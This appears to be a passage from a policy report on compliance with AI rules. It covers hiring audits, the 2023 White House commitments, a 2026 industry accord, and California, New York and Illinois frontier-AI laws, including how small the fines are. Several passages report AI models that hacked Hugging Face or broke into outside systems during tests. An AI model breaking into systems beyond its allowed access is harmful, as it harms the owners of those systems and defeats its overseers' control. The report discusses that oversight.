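|---|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | Strong evidence: 23 of 26 employers that replied thought they were exempt | Likely where a policy does not name the tools and data it covers | Clearer definition |
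| Ignorance | Likely at first, since the city did little sustained outreach | Likely where staff have had no training | Telling people, which is cheap |
| Little chance of being caught | Strong evidence: two complaints in two years | Very likely, especially on personal phones | Detection |
| High cost of complying | Likely where an audit has a poor result | Likely where the chatbot saves a lot of time | A rule people can accept |
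| Belief that others ignore the rule | Possible, since few audits are visible | Possible, since colleagues talk | Detection, and publishing the results |
| Rejection of the rule-maker | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | A rule people can accept |

New York first needs a clearer definition of which hiring systems require an audit. More inspectors would help little under the present rule, because an inspector who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. Both companies in the earlier example would then need an audit. But employers who barely look at the score would also have to pay for one, and would lose a reason to rely less on the software.

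The next step would be to make violations easier to detect. Wright and colleagues also suggest that employers file their audits in one public register. The city could go further and require large employers without an audit to sign a statement that they use no covered tool. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, but a false statement can be the basis for a case, as it was for MORSECORP after it reported a false cybersecurity score of 104 to the Pentagon.

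Employers with poor results would still have a reason to hide them. The city could give employers time to fix the tool before publishing its results, but it cannot protect them from federal discrimination suits. Only Congress could do that, and doing so would hurt applicants whom the software had treated unfairly.

For chatbots the order is different. Companies can write a clear rule in an afternoon, for example that staff must not put customer data into any unapproved tool. Removing most of the reason for breaking the rule is harder, because it means supplying an approved tool that staff want to use. Companies that monitor their computers will then find fewer violations and can concentrate on the uploads that would do serious damage.

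## Safety promises and safety laws for the largest AI developers

About half a dozen American companies build the most powerful AI models, so a state could easily list them, whereas New York City cannot list the employers that owe it a hiring audit. The companies also help write the rules they live under, through promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2026 and through lobbying over state laws. Breaking the promises carries no penalty, and the maximum fine for a first violation of the laws is what Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

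### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers such as helping people with weapons, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

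In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

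The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Anthropic scored 80, Google 77, and Apple scored lowest at 13. The weakest area was protection of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which cannot be right, because with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7 percent the average can't exceed 20.8.) The next weakest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent.

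The single items give a clearer picture than the averages.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every danger on the list | 2 of 16 |
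| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Far fewer could show that they had taken steps that cost money or exposed them to scrutiny.

A company that scored zero on a commitment in this study may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. The researchers had the same trouble as the students who looked for New York's hiring audits. They blamed the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress.

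The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already working in ways that fitted the promises.

### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026 the dangers were less hypothetical. OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and promised outside evaluators embedded access to his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Elon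 Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but did not make such a promise.

On September 29 President Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four things each company agreed to do:

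1. monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
4. name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports.

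The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for audits, but each company picks its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Defence contractors also choose their cybersecurity assessors, but those assessors apply the Pentagon's published requirements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. California began to set such rules in September, when it passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

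Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open.

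The companies took nine weeks to put dates to the promises. On December 3 they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the auditor and announced a plan for its technical controls |
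| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived when Stan wrote on December 6, so it was too early to say who had kept the accord. The board meeting is only an aim, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if no one ever examined a model.

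The task force is the closest thing to an outside overseer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February, to answer its questions. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects, including the control and accountability of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

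The government also has a voluntary arrangement to review new models before their release, under an order Trump signed on June 2. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the signed order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a draft, after the industry objected. In September, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish the framework behind the arrangement, in a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Until the terms are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has met them.

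Companies that police each other also run a legal risk. Four chatbot subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the agreement to slow down broke antitrust law. A statute would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. AEI compared the three and found that all of them deal with safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

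| Law | In force | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | The above, broadly, and from 2028 an independent audit every year | Independent auditors, as well as the state |

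SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. Each must write and publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable and which tests to run, but once it has published the framework, breaking it is an offence with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 thus turns a company's promise into a legal duty, which neither the 2023 commitments nor the accord did.

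The law, SB 53, came out of two rounds of bargaining. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required outside audits, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around their "trust, but verify" approach, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic endorsed the new bill three weeks before it became law. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with the state's. Two trade associations, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it.

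*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. Late amendments also narrowed its whistleblower protections, which *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes as largely illusory. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees a problem has less protection. Whistleblowers matter more here than they would for a speed limit, because only people inside a company can see whether it follows its own framework.

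New York's RAISE Act went through the same process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million and moved the text closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the final version while asking for a national standard. A political committee funded partly by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had meanwhile announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the act. Ten months later Brockman signed Trump's accord for OpenAI.

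Illinois has the most demanding law, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Two months later, six companies promised Trump that they would bring in outside auditors, so it would be hard for them to call the Illinois requirement unreasonable.

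### The first year of California's law

Large developers have published frameworks. Anthropic released one in December 2025, before the law required it, and OpenAI's public commitments include assessing the risk of losing control of a model. This part of the law was easy to obey because several companies already had such documents.

Companies may not do what the documents promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to in its own rules, including the one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court or official has confirmed this.

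Incident reports are harder to judge because the law keeps them out of public records. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The public will therefore get its first count only after the law has been in force for a year.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack, the best-known incident of the year, and that Wiener calls this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, and a model that breaks into another company's computers may cause none of these. Plaintiffs in a private lawsuit over the hack rely mainly on California's computer fraud law, but they also cite SB 53 to argue, according to Duball, that OpenAI cannot use the fact that the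 model acted alone as an excuse.

The state itself appears not to have brought a case under the law in its first year. On September 30, Attorney General Rob Bonta said in an interview that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), by researchers at and around the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have similar laws and can look to California's example when they start enforcing them.

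### What $1 million means to a company this size

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to about $185 million a day. A fine of $1 million is therefore

$1 million / $185 million × 24 hours × 60 = about 8 minutes

of revenue. Becker's calculation makes the problem plainer. Suppose that a proper risk assessment would delay a new model by a week, and that the model would add 2 percent to the company's revenue. The delay costs Anthropic about $26 million in sales. If the company expected a fine of $1 million with complete certainty, skipping the assessment would still pay.

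The smallest developers covered by SB 53's heaviest duties have $500 million in annual revenue. Under the same assumptions, the week costs such a developer about $190,000, so a $1 million fine deters it if the chance of being caught is above roughly one in five. The law is therefore a stronger deterrent for smaller developers, which matter less. Setting the fine as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current pace.

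A violation could expose a developer to more than a single fine. A state could count each missing document as a separate violation. An official finding would help anyone suing the company, and Anthropic's share prospectus already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A scandal might also lead to stricter laws. These risks probably matter more to the largest developers than the fine does, though nobody can quantify them.

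### Do companies obey because they helped to write the rules?

Since the fine is so small, any compliance with SB 53 needs another explanation. Supporters of industry's role in writing rules think firms follow the rules because they find them reasonable, which is Tyler's argument about legitimacy applied to companies. There is also a practical argument for involving developers, who know far more than legislators about what makes a test useful. Critics think firms follow such rules because the rules require little. A company that has bargained a rule down to what it already does can comply without changing anything.

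Both explanations predict the same behaviour on easy duties, so only the hard duties can show which is right. On those, the 2023 scores favour the critics. All the companies had accepted the commitments, and the first seven had worked them out with the White House, yet few could show that they had done the expensive parts. The bargaining over the laws also supports the critics. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required audits, but accepted the RAISE Act after its fines had been cut by 90%. The review period in Trump's June order also fell from 90 days to 30 before the companies agreed to it.

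Some of the evidence goes against the critics. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, though no rule required either. Companies also disclosed break-ins by their models that SB 53 probably did not require them to report. But the companies were under intense public attention at the time, and some of the victims were government agencies that might have exposed the incidents themselves. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing, to keep releases on schedule. This mixed record is roughly what one would expect of a company that accepts safety rules in principle but finds them burdensome when they would delay a release.

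Acceptance seems to help with duties that are easy to meet or that the public is watching, and to do little for the rest. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few companies and one scoring exercise that had access only to public documents. The accord's audits will give a better test, though a clean audit will be weak evidence because the company chose the auditor. The case for acceptance will be much stronger if a company publishes an embarrassing finding and then delays a model to fix the problem.

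A high compliance rate is the wrong goal, because a rule that many companies break can reduce risk more than one they all follow. Suppose every company follows an easy rule that cuts each one's risk of causing a disaster by 5 percent, while only half follow a demanding rule that cuts it by 40 percent. If the companies pose equal risks, the easy rule lowers the total risk by 5 percent and the demanding one by 20 percent. The 55 mph limit worked this way, slowing even drivers who broke it. The comparison fails if one careless developer could cause the whole disaster, because the demanding rule then has to constrain that developer.

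### Regulating the companies directly

Congress had to use highway money to get states to set speed limits because the anti-commandeering rule kept it from ordering them to. That rule does not protect companies. Congress can regulate AI developers that sell across state lines, and a state can regulate those that do business with its residents. New York's RAISE Act, for example, can apply to OpenAI without the company accepting a grant.

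Conditions on government funding would also have little influence on the largest developers, because they depend on income from customers rather than government money. Anthropic, for example, could afford to give up its Pentagon agreement.

The usual argument against direct regulation, that the government cannot watch everyone, applies less to frontier AI developers than to drivers on the interstates because there are so few developers. New York has already opened a register for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and one inspector could visit them all in a month. Understanding what the inspector found would be harder, because that takes people who can read a safety evaluation and notice what it left out. Most people with that skill work for the companies, at salaries that a state agency cannot match.

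Politics stands in the way at the federal level. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology and that consensus was "elusive". Federal attempts to block the state laws continue. For now the binding rules come from the states and, increasingly, from lawsuits. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which goes further than any of the three state laws.
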